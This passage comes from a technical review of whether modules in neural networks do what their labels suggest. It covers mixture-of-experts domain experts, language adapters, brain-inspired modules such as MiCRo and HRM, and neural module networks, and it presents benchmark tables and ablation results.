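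Separate training produced specialists. In DEMix, each expert predicted text from its own domain better than the other seven did. The table shows some of Shi and colleagues' scores for individual experts and for the merged model.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | News writing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 55.9 |
| Mathematics expert | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 50.6 |
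| Code expert | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 | 29.5 |
| News expert | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 36.4 |
| All eight experts merged | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 60.4 |

The experts got much worse outside their domains, and the code expert's MMLU score is close to the 25% that guessing would give. But the mathematics expert improved at coding about three quarters as much as the code expert did. In Branch-Train-MiX, too, mathematics training raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 12.8 to 25.0, while code training raised it to 31.7. The mathematics text may have contained some code, or the two subjects may share skills. Either way, an expert labeled by its training data can also improve in other domains.

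The domains were also less distinct than their labels. Gururangan and colleagues compared DEMix with an ordinary model using perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss (a perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens). In their largest models, DEMix did better on product reviews (12.6 against 14.0) but worse on Reddit (30.6 against 28.4), and the two models tied on average. On eight new domains, even the best single expert for each did worse than the ordinary model, with an average perplexity of 21.1 against 17.8.

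Mixing the experts fixed this. The team weighted each expert by how well it had predicted the text so far:

weight of expert j = p(text so far | j) p(j) / Σ p(text so far | i) p(i), summed over all experts i

Here p(j) is the weight the expert starts with. If a medical expert and a news expert start with equal weights and the medical expert gives the text twice the probability, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3. Estimating the starting weights from a sample of each new domain lowered perplexity to 17.0. Even on the Reddit text used in training, the Reddit expert received only about 80% of the weight, and most of the rest went to the web text and news experts.

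### What joint training changes

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their merged model on all the domains together so that the router could learn which expert to use. The router learned to use the experts in ways they had not intended. Without a load-balancing loss, it relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. With the loss, the code expert became the main expert for both code and mathematics.

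In a shorter comparison, removing the load-balancing loss raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 29.8% to 34.6% but lowered the HumanEval coding score from 27.4 to 19.5. Even with the loss, the model used the mathematics expert more for harder competition problems than for grade-school ones. The team suggests that the easier problems depend more on common sense and basic arithmetic.

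Changes to the experts' parameters probably played little part in this. When the team dropped the load-balancing loss and also froze the experts during joint training, the average score was 34.7, compared with 34.6 when the experts could change. An expert can therefore keep what it learned while the router stops using it for its intended domain. The team counted routing decisions but did not ablate the experts, so we don't know how much the merged model's performance on mathematics depended on the code expert.

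The knowledge inside an expert seems to depend on the expert's parts staying together. When the team cut up the four trained experts and built each new expert from a piece of every old one, the average score fell from 34.7 to 22.2.

### What disappears with a removed expert?

If an expert holds everything the model learned from a domain, removing the expert should leave a model equivalent to one never trained on that domain. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch without one domain. The table gives perplexity on the omitted domain.

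| Domain | All experts | Expert removed | Never trained on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing an expert produced 83% of the increase caused by never training on its domain. Removal was even more damaging for web text and one of the news collections. But the attention layers had learned from every domain, so the team warns that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain's content.

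FlexOlmo closes this gap, because a contributor's data never changes the shared layers. Deleting the expert and its router row removes that data's influence entirely. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, news writing got worse and other tasks barely changed. But this was a mild test, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing without the news data, not far below the merged model's 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert would have been more revealing, since the public model scored only 8.2 on mathematics.

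Removing a dataset's influence also does not necessarily remove the related ability. Without its code expert, the merged model could probably still write some code, because the mathematics expert can. This matters for hazardous knowledge, where the aim is usually to remove the ability itself.

Freezing the shared layers may also work better for knowledge than for behavior. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applied the idea to post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. Keeping all the shared layers frozen made the experts significantly worse. The researchers suspect that feed-forward layers can store new knowledge by themselves, but that new behavior also requires changes to attention. They changed how they trained the experts, and after merging them, froze everything except the router.

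### Grouping experts by document

Other researchers have tried to get useful groups of experts without domain labels. ModuleFormer, a 2023 model, was trained to maximize the mutual information between tokens and experts. Its designers compared it only with models without experts. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it, their version did no better than a standard MoE model and got much worse when they kept fewer than 40% of the experts.

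Their own model, EMO, relies on the fact that the tokens in a document usually share a subject. During training, each document gets a pool of experts, and all its tokens must choose from that pool. If p_t(i) is the router's probability for expert i on token t, and the document has T tokens, the pool is

D = the d experts with the highest average (1/T) Σ p_t(i), summed over the tokens

The router then sets the probability of every expert outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to 1:

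p̂_t(i) = p_t(i) / Σ p_t(j), summed over the experts j in D

Suppose a document has two tokens, the pool has room for two experts, and each token uses one.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. Token 1 goes to expert 1, as it would in a standard model. Token 2 would normally go to expert 4, but now goes to expert 2 with a weight of 0.35/0.45, or 0.78.

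The load-balancing loss works against this rule when computed over only a few documents, which made training unstable. Computing it across many documents solved the problem, because different documents can use different pools.

The pool's size also matters. In early tests, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU when it used 32 experts, but 33.6% when it used all 128. EMO therefore draws a new pool size at random for each training document, which raised the scores to 37.0% and 38.1%, respectively.

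### Does EMO divide the work by subject?

The main version of EMO has 14 billion parameters, uses 1 billion of them per token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min compared it with a standard MoE model of the same design, trained on the same data. For each exam subject, they kept the experts that the router favored on sample questions and deleted the rest from every layer.

With only 25% of their experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. A 15-point loss would leave the standard model at about 27% on MMLU, hardly better than guessing. Engmann and colleagues removed most of the active experts in OLMoE's early layers with little effect, but only in one layer at a time.

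The team also tried a stronger selection method, Easy-EP, in case the first had missed experts for each subject in the standard model, but that model still broke down when few experts remained. For EMO, the two methods worked about equally well, while randomly chosen subsets quickly fell to chance performance, so the choice of experts mattered.

The standard model's routing clusters follow word classes, while EMO's correspond to topics such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews. The pool rule directly encourages consistent routing within a document, so it isn't surprising that a document's tokens mostly fall into one cluster. But different documents on the same topic also came to share experts, even though the rule doesn't involve topics. In a test with 24 domains labeled by people, most pairs of domains had a routing similarity above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in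 EMO. The separation was clearest in later layers.

This organization seems to have a small cost when the whole model is in use:

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The designers describe the two models as matching. EMO is lower on four of the five rows, but by less than two points, and one training run of each model isn't enough to tell whether gaps that small are real.

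EMO's designers chose how the experts would be grouped, but not what each expert would do. They had to identify the experts for each subject after training, though a single exam prompt with a few worked examples was enough to pick a good subset. A developer who wants a medical group can't reserve experts for it in advance, and has no guarantee that training will form one.

The experiments also show only that a group of experts is sufficient for a subject, not that the other experts lack the ability. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off experts for gambling or biomedical knowledge, but their tests kept the relevant experts instead of removing them. The groups also aren't fully self-contained. When the team gave a 32-expert subset extra training and put it back into the full model, the full model improved but still did worse than the subset alone.

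A standard model can acquire some of this structure late in training. One such model trained on a trillion tokens without the pool rule, then on 50 billion more with it. With 32 experts per layer, it scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO and about 32% for the standard model without the rule.

### Does a language adapter handle its language?

An adapter is a small module that developers add to each layer of an existing model. In *MAD-X*, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020) used adapters to carry skills from one language to another. Each adapter shrinks a token's vector h, sets negative numbers to zero, expands the result and adds it to the layer's existing output r:

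adapter output = U · ReLU(D · h) + r

D and U are the learned matrices that shrink and expand the vector. To make a Quechua adapter, the researchers freeze the original model and train only the adapter to fill in missing words in Quechua text. They make an English adapter the same way. Next, they freeze the English adapter and train a task adapter on top of it with labeled English examples, for instance to recognize names. Finally, they replace the English adapter with the Quechua one. If each adapter has learned its role, the model should now recognize names in Quechua.

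Adding language adapters to task adapters raised the average F1 score for recognizing names across 16 languages from 29.8 to 37.6 (on a scale of 0 to 100). But this comparison doesn't show whether each language needs its own adapter.

Kunz and Holmström (2024) tested this directly in *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, using two multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognizing paraphrases, and choosing the more likely cause or effect. They trained the models in one language and tested them in others. The table shows average accuracy.

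| Language adapter during the test | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped for the new language's adapter | 72.6% | 62.7% |
| Original language's adapter kept | 70.2% | 64.8% |
| Removed after training | 71.0% | 59.8% |
| Never used, even in training | 72.6% | 64.9% |

Swapping in the correct language adapter helped XLM-R but hurt mBERT, though it should have helped consistently if the adapters did what their names suggest. Models that had never used a language adapter did at least as well as any others. Removing the adapter also hurt mBERT, probably because the task adapter had learned to work with a language adapter beneath it, rather than because the language adapter did essential language work.

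Results varied widely around the averages. After the models learned in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the Swahili adapter raised XLM-R's accuracy in Swahili from 59.0% to 65.2%, but the Arabic adapter lowered mBERT's accuracy in Arabic from 62.7% to 38.7%, near the 33% expected from guessing. On two-option questions about causes and effects, swapping raised XLM-R's average accuracy only from 52.0% to 53.8%.

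Kunz and Holmström think most of the ability comes from the original models, which already knew nearly all of these languages. Other results fit this explanation. In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) found that an adapted model's predictions develop mostly in the original language, and that the new language becomes prominent only in the last layers. They could skip small groups of adapters without reducing performance. *How to Tune a Multilingual Encoder Model for Germanic Languages* (2025) found no significant benefit from language adapters when the model already knew the language and had task examples in it.

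A newer study asks how much an adapter's training language matters when it learns a task. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, trained adapters on the same task in English and in other languages, using three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Unlike the adapters in MAD-X, each one had to learn the task and the language together. The researchers then moved in steps from the English adapter's parameters to the other adapter's:

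θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_English + α θ_other, with α from 0 to 1

On sentence judgments and question answering, performance in the other language mostly stayed flat along the path. The English adapter was already about as good on these tasks as the adapter trained in that language. On mathematics, however, performance either dipped along the path or rose toward the other language's adapter.

But the mathematics result depends on only four cases. The team tested 27 combinations of model and language, and in the other 23 the adapter trained in the other language made the original model worse, so it could not serve as a standard. In most of the four cases, the difference disappeared after the team retrained only the early or only the middle third of the English adapter's layers on 500 problems in the other language. Training the middle layers on more English mathematics data also helped, and did so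 more than training the early layers on ordinary text in the other language. Much of what the English adapter lacked was therefore probably mathematical skill rather than knowledge of the language.

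## Do brain-inspired modules do what their brain counterparts do?

Brain-inspired modules sometimes do part of what their counterparts in the brain do, but their names don't reliably indicate which part. In a language model with four experts named after brain networks, the logic expert kept close to its role, but the social expert did so much less. In a puzzle-solving model with a "planner" and a "worker", the planner held the developing solution on one task and the worker held it on another. Ordinary language models built without brain-like parts have also separated some of the same abilities.

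### Four experts named after brain networks

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata et al., 2026) describes MiCRo, a model whose experts get their roles through training data, as in DEMix and FlexOlmo. The roles are based on networks of brain regions that neuroscientists have found to respond mainly to certain kinds of tasks.

| Expert | Brain network | What activates the network in people |
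|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | Sentences, but not arithmetic or music |
| Logic | Multiple demand network | Difficult tasks of many kinds |
| Social | Theory of mind network | Thinking about other people's beliefs and intentions |
| World | Default mode network | Rest, remembering, imagining events |

The team started from small language models with up to 3 billion parameters. They copied every layer four times, including its attention part, and added a router that sends each token to one of the four copies. Training then had three stages:

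1. The experts trained on 3,055 examples from 19 datasets, about 1,000 each for logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. OpenAI's o1 model wrote most of the step-by-step answers, and GPT-4o labeled each sentence with one of the four experts. All of a sentence's tokens went to the expert on its label.
2. The team froze everything except the routers and trained those on the same examples. The routers did not learn from the labels. They learned which experts predicted the next token best.
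3. The whole model trained end to end on 939,000 general examples without labels.

In the last stage of training, nothing in the loss kept the experts in their roles, and there were about 300 general examples for every labeled one.

The modules' assigned roles differ from those of the brain networks. The default mode network is active when people rest or daydream, but the world expert was trained on biology, chemistry, spatial puzzles, and questions about cause and effect. Even if it did exactly what it was trained to do, it would match the default mode network only loosely. The multiple demand network responds to difficulty in general, whereas the logic expert was trained on mathematics, logic, and physics.

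### Which roles survived training?

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the routing hardly changed during the third stage in a model based on Llama-3.2-1B. Arithmetic still went mostly to the logic expert, and questions about people's feelings to the social expert. The team also tested the model on 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for an earlier study. The more a sentence was about someone's mental state, the more the router favored the social expert (a correlation of 0.7). In the early layers, the language expert processed most tokens regardless of subject, although nothing in the training required this.

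Ablation clearly supported the intended role of only one reasoning expert, the logic expert. Removing it greatly reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly raised accuracy. A double dissociation would also require a social ability that depends on the social expert and not the logic expert. Evidence for this was mixed, with some groups of exam questions depending mainly on one expert and others on several. The choice of tests may partly explain this. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4o sorted the tasks by expert, and its social group included movie recommendations, sports and a puzzle about who is lying.

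The language expert behaved least like its brain counterpart. Removing it lowered scores on nearly every test in both the earlier and the later version. The team notes that in people, damage to the language network can impair language while leaving general reasoning intact. One reason for the difference is that a person can receive a mathematics problem in symbols or pictures, while the model receives everything as text. Another is routing, because if most tokens pass through the language expert in the early layers, removing it disrupts what every later expert receives. The expert seems to have learned to do early processing of any text, which is a broader role than that of the brain's language network.

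The result also depended on giving each expert its own copy of the attention part. The team tried the same three stages on ordinary MoE layers, in which the experts share one attention part. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model still specialized as intended, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family, SmolLM2, did not. Two smaller SmolLM2 models specialized partially and often sent tokens to the language expert regardless of subject. The labeled examples were the same for every model, so good examples alone do not guarantee that experts take on their intended roles.

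### Do brain-like roles improve the model?

The team trained two other models for comparison. One had the same four-expert structure and the same data but no assigned roles, and the other was not divided into experts. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU, BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and two sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Undivided | Four experts, no roles | MiCRo |
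|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 12.2 | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 18.1 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.4 | 22.2 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.3 | 37.8 | 39.4 |

In the Llama models, splitting the layers into experts with no assigned roles lowered scores by more than 3 points, and assigning roles recovered some or most of the loss. MiCRo did not beat the undivided Llama models on average. Its advantage is that people can see and adjust which experts it uses. For example, it gave more empathetic answers with only the social and language experts active, and more analytical ones with only the logic and language experts.

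The comparison shows that a division by role can be better than none, but not that the brain's division is better than another, such as a division by school subject. Testing that would take a model with equally consistent labels unrelated to the brain.

The team also compared the models with people on CogBench, which turns seven psychology experiments into text and measures ten aspects of behavior, such as risk taking. A score s of 0 means random behavior and 1 means average human behavior. The error on each measure is

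|s − 1| / max(1, s)

so a model that scores half the human value and one that scores twice the human value both have an error of 0.5. The 1-billion-parameter MiCRo was closer to human behavior than its two comparison models. But this is a test of the whole model's output, and a network can behave like a person without dividing the work as a brain does.

### Tests borrowed from neuroscience

A more direct test uses localizers, the experiments neuroscientists use to find a network in an individual brain. To find the language network, they compare responses to sentences with responses to lists of invented words, and keep the regions where the difference is largest. AlKhamissi and colleagues did the same with the units in MiCRo, selecting the 10% that responded most selectively and counting how many were in each expert.

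In the first version of the study, the language and multiple demand network localizers picked out the language and logic experts, but the theory of mind localizer did not pick out the social expert. In the later version, the multiple demand localizer still picked out the logic expert in both Llama models, but the language localizer favored the language expert only in the early layers and the world expert in the later ones. The theory of mind localizer was still weak at finding the social expert, though it did better in the larger model.

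AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that theory of mind has to emerge before a localizer can find it, or that the test was too small. It had only 10 pairs of items, compared with 240 in the language test and 100 in the multiple-demand test. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) have since used a much larger set of items to study theory of mind in language models, so researchers could now check whether the small test was the problem.

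The localizer and the ablation give consistent results for the logic expert, but the main evidence for the social expert is still the routing, which is weaker evidence than either of those.

### A planner and a worker

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) takes a different idea from the brain, that some regions work slowly on abstract plans while others work quickly on details. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the Singapore lab Sapient, describes a network of 27 million parameters that solves Sudoku puzzles, mazes and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few colored grids. It has a slow high-level module, H, and a fast low-level module, L. Each keeps a state, a set of numbers that it updates repeatedly:

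z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) at every T-th step

Here x is the puzzle, and f_L and f_H are the two modules. With the default settings, L updates twice and then H updates once, and this cycle runs twice. The model reads its answer from z_H. An outer loop can repeat the whole process to refine the answer.

H is intended to plan and L to work out the details. The equations make H slower than L and prevent it from receiving the puzzle directly, but they don't require H's state to be a plan.

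Sapient's evidence for a brain-like hierarchy is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a module's activity spreads over:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Activity that varies equally along 30 directions and not at all along any others has a ratio of 30. On 100 Sudoku puzzles, the trained model had a ratio of about 90 for H and 30 for L. Before training, both were close to 41. The researchers compare this difference with a similar hierarchy in the mouse cortex.

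Training clearly made the two modules different, but a high participation ratio doesn't show that H is a planner. H has to supply the answer for every cell of the Sudoku grid, and this alone may require many directions.

### Does the hierarchy explain the score?

HRM attracted wide attention because it reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 puzzles. ARC Prize, in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, measured 32% on puzzles that are not public, and then looked for the source of the performance. (ARC Prize is the organization that runs the benchmark.)

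Its researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture of language models, with the same number of parameters. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning, and the two did equally well with a single pass of the outer loop. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

The outer loop mattered much more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on a single pass than a model trained with only one.

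Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed H. They gave L eight layers, where the original had four in each module, and updated L at every step. This version performed about as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

These experiments test how much the design contributes to performance, not what each module computes. Even if H plans well in the original HRM, an undivided network could score the same by doing that planning in its own layers. A two-module design could also raise the score for a reason unrelated to planning, for instance because a slowly changing state makes the network less likely to memorize its training examples. To learn what H does, researchers have to look inside the trained model.

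### What do the two states contain?

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) does this, and finds that the division of labor depends on the task. On Sudoku, the developing solution is in the H state. On mazes, it is in the L state, because the model has largely finished the task after a single update of H. The architecture and names are the same for both tasks, so neither determines what the modules do. Finding the solution in a module's state also doesn't show which module computed it.

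Some other analyses can't settle the question. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), for example, treats a whole cycle of H and L updates as one step, so its results apply to the two modules together.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) grew out of a simpler account of the two states. In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau criticizes HRM's biological arguments for making it hard to tell which parts help and why. The paper drops the hierarchy and renames the states. The H state becomes y, the current answer, and the L state becomes z, the reasoning behind it. A single network updates both:

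z ← net(x, y, z), six times

y ← net(y, z), once

The model runs this cycle three times before each refinement. According to *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025), z works like a memory of how the model reached its current guess. The network can turn z into a solution, although z doesn't directly correspond to one.

TRM therefore uses one module for both roles. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) points out that any difference between TRM's high-level and low-level steps must come from the context of each step and the states themselves. In the formulas, for example, the network receives the puzzle x when it updates z but not when it updates y.

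"Answer" is a better-supported name for the H state than "plan" because training compares the output read from that state with the correct answer. This loss on the module's own output is the fourth step on the five-step scale. It ensures that the state can yield an answer at the end but does not determine what the state holds before then, which may be why the solution was in the L state on mazes.

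*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) offers another reason to keep two states. With one state that updates directly, the network got more than 99% of its training examples right but only 52.5–57.4% of the test examples. The paper argues that y prevents this overfitting because it changes slowly and with a delay. If so, y may still hold the answer, but it could improve the score without doing anything like the abstract planning that HRM's designers had in mind.

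### Comparing networks with brain recordings

Researchers use localizers to find what a module responds to and ablation to find what happens without it. They can also compare a network's activity with recordings from a brain. In mammals, the ventral visual pathway is more important for recognizing objects and the dorsal pathway for processing motion. In *The Functional Specialization of Visual Cortex Emerges from Training Parallel Pathways* (2021), Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues built a network with two parallel pathways and assigned neither a role. They trained it to predict what comes next in videos and compared its activity with recordings from the visual cortex of mice.

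One pathway came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. When the team instead trained a two-pathway network to name the actions in videos, it did not develop this division. Having two pathways made specialization possible, but whether it occurred depended on the training objective. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and Barto's expert networks likewise divided the "what" and "where" tasks under a training procedure that rewarded division.

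AlKhamissi and colleagues want to compare each MiCRo expert with its corresponding brain network, but say that suitable recordings are scarce outside the language network. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made a related comparison using brain recordings of people listening to stories or reading sentences. Their six "experts", for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content, are versions of a whole language model, not modules inside one. The team made them either by adding an instruction to the prompt or by training a small adapter on text from the domain.

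For each expert, they fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's activations, and tested it on new text. They then ranked the six experts in each brain region by how much better they predicted activity inside the region than outside it. The main measure is

displacement = 3.5 − average rank of each region's own expert

because random ranks from 1 to 6 average 3.5. If the six matching experts ranked 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 3, their average would be 2 and the displacement 1.5.

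Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of three models, two ways of making experts and three sets of recordings, and statistically significant in 12. The largest displacement, 1.56, came from a set with only three participants. In the largest set, with 49 people, displacement ranged from 0.07 to 0.42, so the matching expert's average rank was between 3.1 and 3.4. The matching expert's advantage in predicting activity was also small, raising the correlation between predicted and actual activity by about 0.001 across all 62 participants. The effect is consistent in direction but far too small to treat an expert as a stand-in for its brain region.

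The study's controls are unusually thorough. The team built five further families of models by similar methods:

- Untrained adapters with random parameters, as large as the real ones.
- Six adapters trained on the same mixture of all the domains.
- Prompts for irrelevant expertise, such as zebra stripes or vintage typewriters.
- Adapters trained on text in an unusual style, such as pirate English.
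- Prompts that list a domain's vocabulary without asking the model to be an expert in it.

In 14 of the 18 combinations, the real experts matched their regions better than 95% of the possible pairings of regions with adapters trained on the mixture. The adapters for unusual styles differed from one another almost four times as much as the real experts did, but these differences were not in the regions that the domains predict. A large change to a model is therefore not enough to produce the match.

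The vocabulary lists were a harder control. The real experts beat them in seven of nine comparisons, but for the model Qwen3-8B, the lists did as well or better on both sets of story recordings. Some of the match may come from the topics the words bring to mind rather than from a different kind of processing. A linear formula can't distinguish these explanations, since a brain region and a model may both track mentions of people without reasoning about them in the same way.

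The spatial experts made by training were clearly specialized in spatial text, but they ranked no better than chance in the corresponding brain region. The spatial experts made by prompting did match that region. A prompt changes no parameters, so the original model must already have been able to produce this match. Sourati and colleagues conclude that specialization amplifies existing structure.

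### Specialization that nobody designed

Han and colleagues looked for this kind of structure directly in their study of 46 tasks, which found separate neurons for language and formal reasoning. Their six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and no experts with assigned roles. Pairs of tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, and pairs from different domains shared 3.0%. Randomly chosen sets of the same size would share less than 0.1%, so even unrelated tasks rely on some of the same neurons.

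When the team grouped the tasks only by their shared neurons, the groups largely matched the four domains taken from neuroscience, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so dividing the model by layer would not have separated the domains. Language neurons also appeared in the early layers, where MiCRo's router mainly uses the language expert.

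Replacing a task's most important neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Formal reasoning heavily influences the first average because it includes 20 of the 46 tasks. If each domain counts equally, the average same-domain drop is about 19 points. Social reasoning had the smallest drop, and it was also the hardest role to confirm in MiCRo.

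The contrast with the designed model is sharpest for language. After the team disabled the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before. After they disabled the neurons for physical reasoning, the models wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. These effects are much closer to what brain damage does in people than the collapse that followed the removal of MiCRo's language expert.

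However, the two ablations differ greatly in size. Han's team changed 0.1% of the neurons, while removing a MiCRo expert takes out one of the four copies of every layer. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a nearly identical question is also a mild intervention, though setting them to zero or to their average gave similar results. MiCRo might contain equally selective language neurons that a whole-expert ablation can't isolate.

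Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could explain some of the shared neurons. The team therefore examined GPT-2, an older model that can represent the meanings of such words but performs at chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Part of the pattern also remained unexplained when the team controlled directly for similarity of meaning. The link to the brain is less secure, because many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. The team assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what neuroscientists know about each network in general.

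Han and colleagues argue that the separation can't depend on saving energy, a common explanation for specialized brain regions, because training doesn't penalize a language model for using more neurons. They suggest, but did not test, that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, both when the model runs and when it learns. This explanation would have to explain why the small networks in Qian and colleagues' experiments mixed independent functions until the researchers penalized mixing.

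## Do modules with human-readable outputs mean what their labels say?

Modules' human-readable outputs often don't mean what their labels say. An output can have the wrong meaning, as when a "red light" detector responds to pedestrians. Providing labels for the outputs helps mainly with this problem. An output can also have the right meaning but carry other information, and limiting what the outputs can express helps mainly with that. The evidence comes from neural module networks, concept bottleneck models, and systems that combine a neural network with fixed logical rules.

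### How a question becomes a program

A neural module network answers a question by assembling small modules into a program. A parser translates the question, and the network then runs the modules. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

Here, "find" should locate all the dogs in an image, "filter" should keep only the black ones, and "count" should give the number of dogs in each group. The sentence is true if the two counts are equal. Another module, "relocate", should move from an object to something related to it, such as from a dog to its tongue.

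People can read the signals that pass between these modules. An object detector proposes boxes around parts of the image, and each module gives every box a probability, so anyone can check whether the boxes that the "find" module selects for "dogs" contain dogs.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) systematically tested whether modules' outputs matched their labels. The networks judged whether a sentence correctly described two images. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should select. The researchers scored the modules with F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of correct boxes that were selected. The best possible score was 0.89, because the object detector did not propose a suitable box for every object. The researchers supplied the correct programs,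 so parser mistakes could not lower the scores.

The most flexible network classified 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a network without modules (71.7%). But its modules had an average F1 of only 0.11. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, yet "count" returned the correct answer, three.

### Which changes made the modules more faithful?

The "count" module could do this because it received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it could detect the objects itself. Subramanian and colleagues tried two simpler versions. One only adds up the probabilities, so its count depends entirely on the modules before it. It can miscount, because 20 boxes that each have a probability of 5% add up to one object. The other has fewer than 300 parameters, which it uses to ignore overlapping and unlikely boxes.

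They also gave each module its words without information from the rest of the sentence. In the phrase "red car", a language model's vector for "car" can include the fact that the car is red. With that vector, the "find" module might select only red cars, leaving nothing for "filter" to remove. Finally, they trained "find" and "filter" in advance on another dataset with labeled boxes.

| Network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | find | filter | relocate |
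|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| "Count" adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Small "count" | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Small "count", other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Small "count", labeled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Small "count", both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
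| Best possible | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Together, the changes raised the average F1 from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. But "relocate", which had no labels of its own, did not improve. The team points out that it often handles small objects, which are hard to draw boxes around. The F1 for "find" also varied by word, from 0.71 for dogs to 0.05 for safety pins, so a module may match its name only for common objects.

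The team ran similar tests on questions about text passages, using a loss where lower is better. Extra labels for the modules that find numbers and dates improved the loss from 11.2 to 6.5 without hurting the answers. In networks trained without example programs, removing a module that could answer questions directly improved the loss from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer quality by 2.7 points. The paper also concludes that networks need separate modules for sorting and comparison, because other modules otherwise take over that work. The evidence for this is less clear, since the network without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4, which is worse than the network with extra labels but better than the one without extra labels.

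More faithful modules sometimes helped with new kinds of questions, but not always. One text network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums, and labels for its modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. Among the image networks, however, the least faithful one tended to generalize best.

### The concept layer

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts, then uses only those concepts to predict the answer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to grade arthritis from knee x-rays. Its concept layer has ten outputs for features such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. A doctor who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artifact in the image can correct that output and get a new grade.

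Let g be the part that turns an x-ray x into concept scores, and f the part that turns the scores into a grade. The prediction is f(g(x)). There are three ways to train the two parts:

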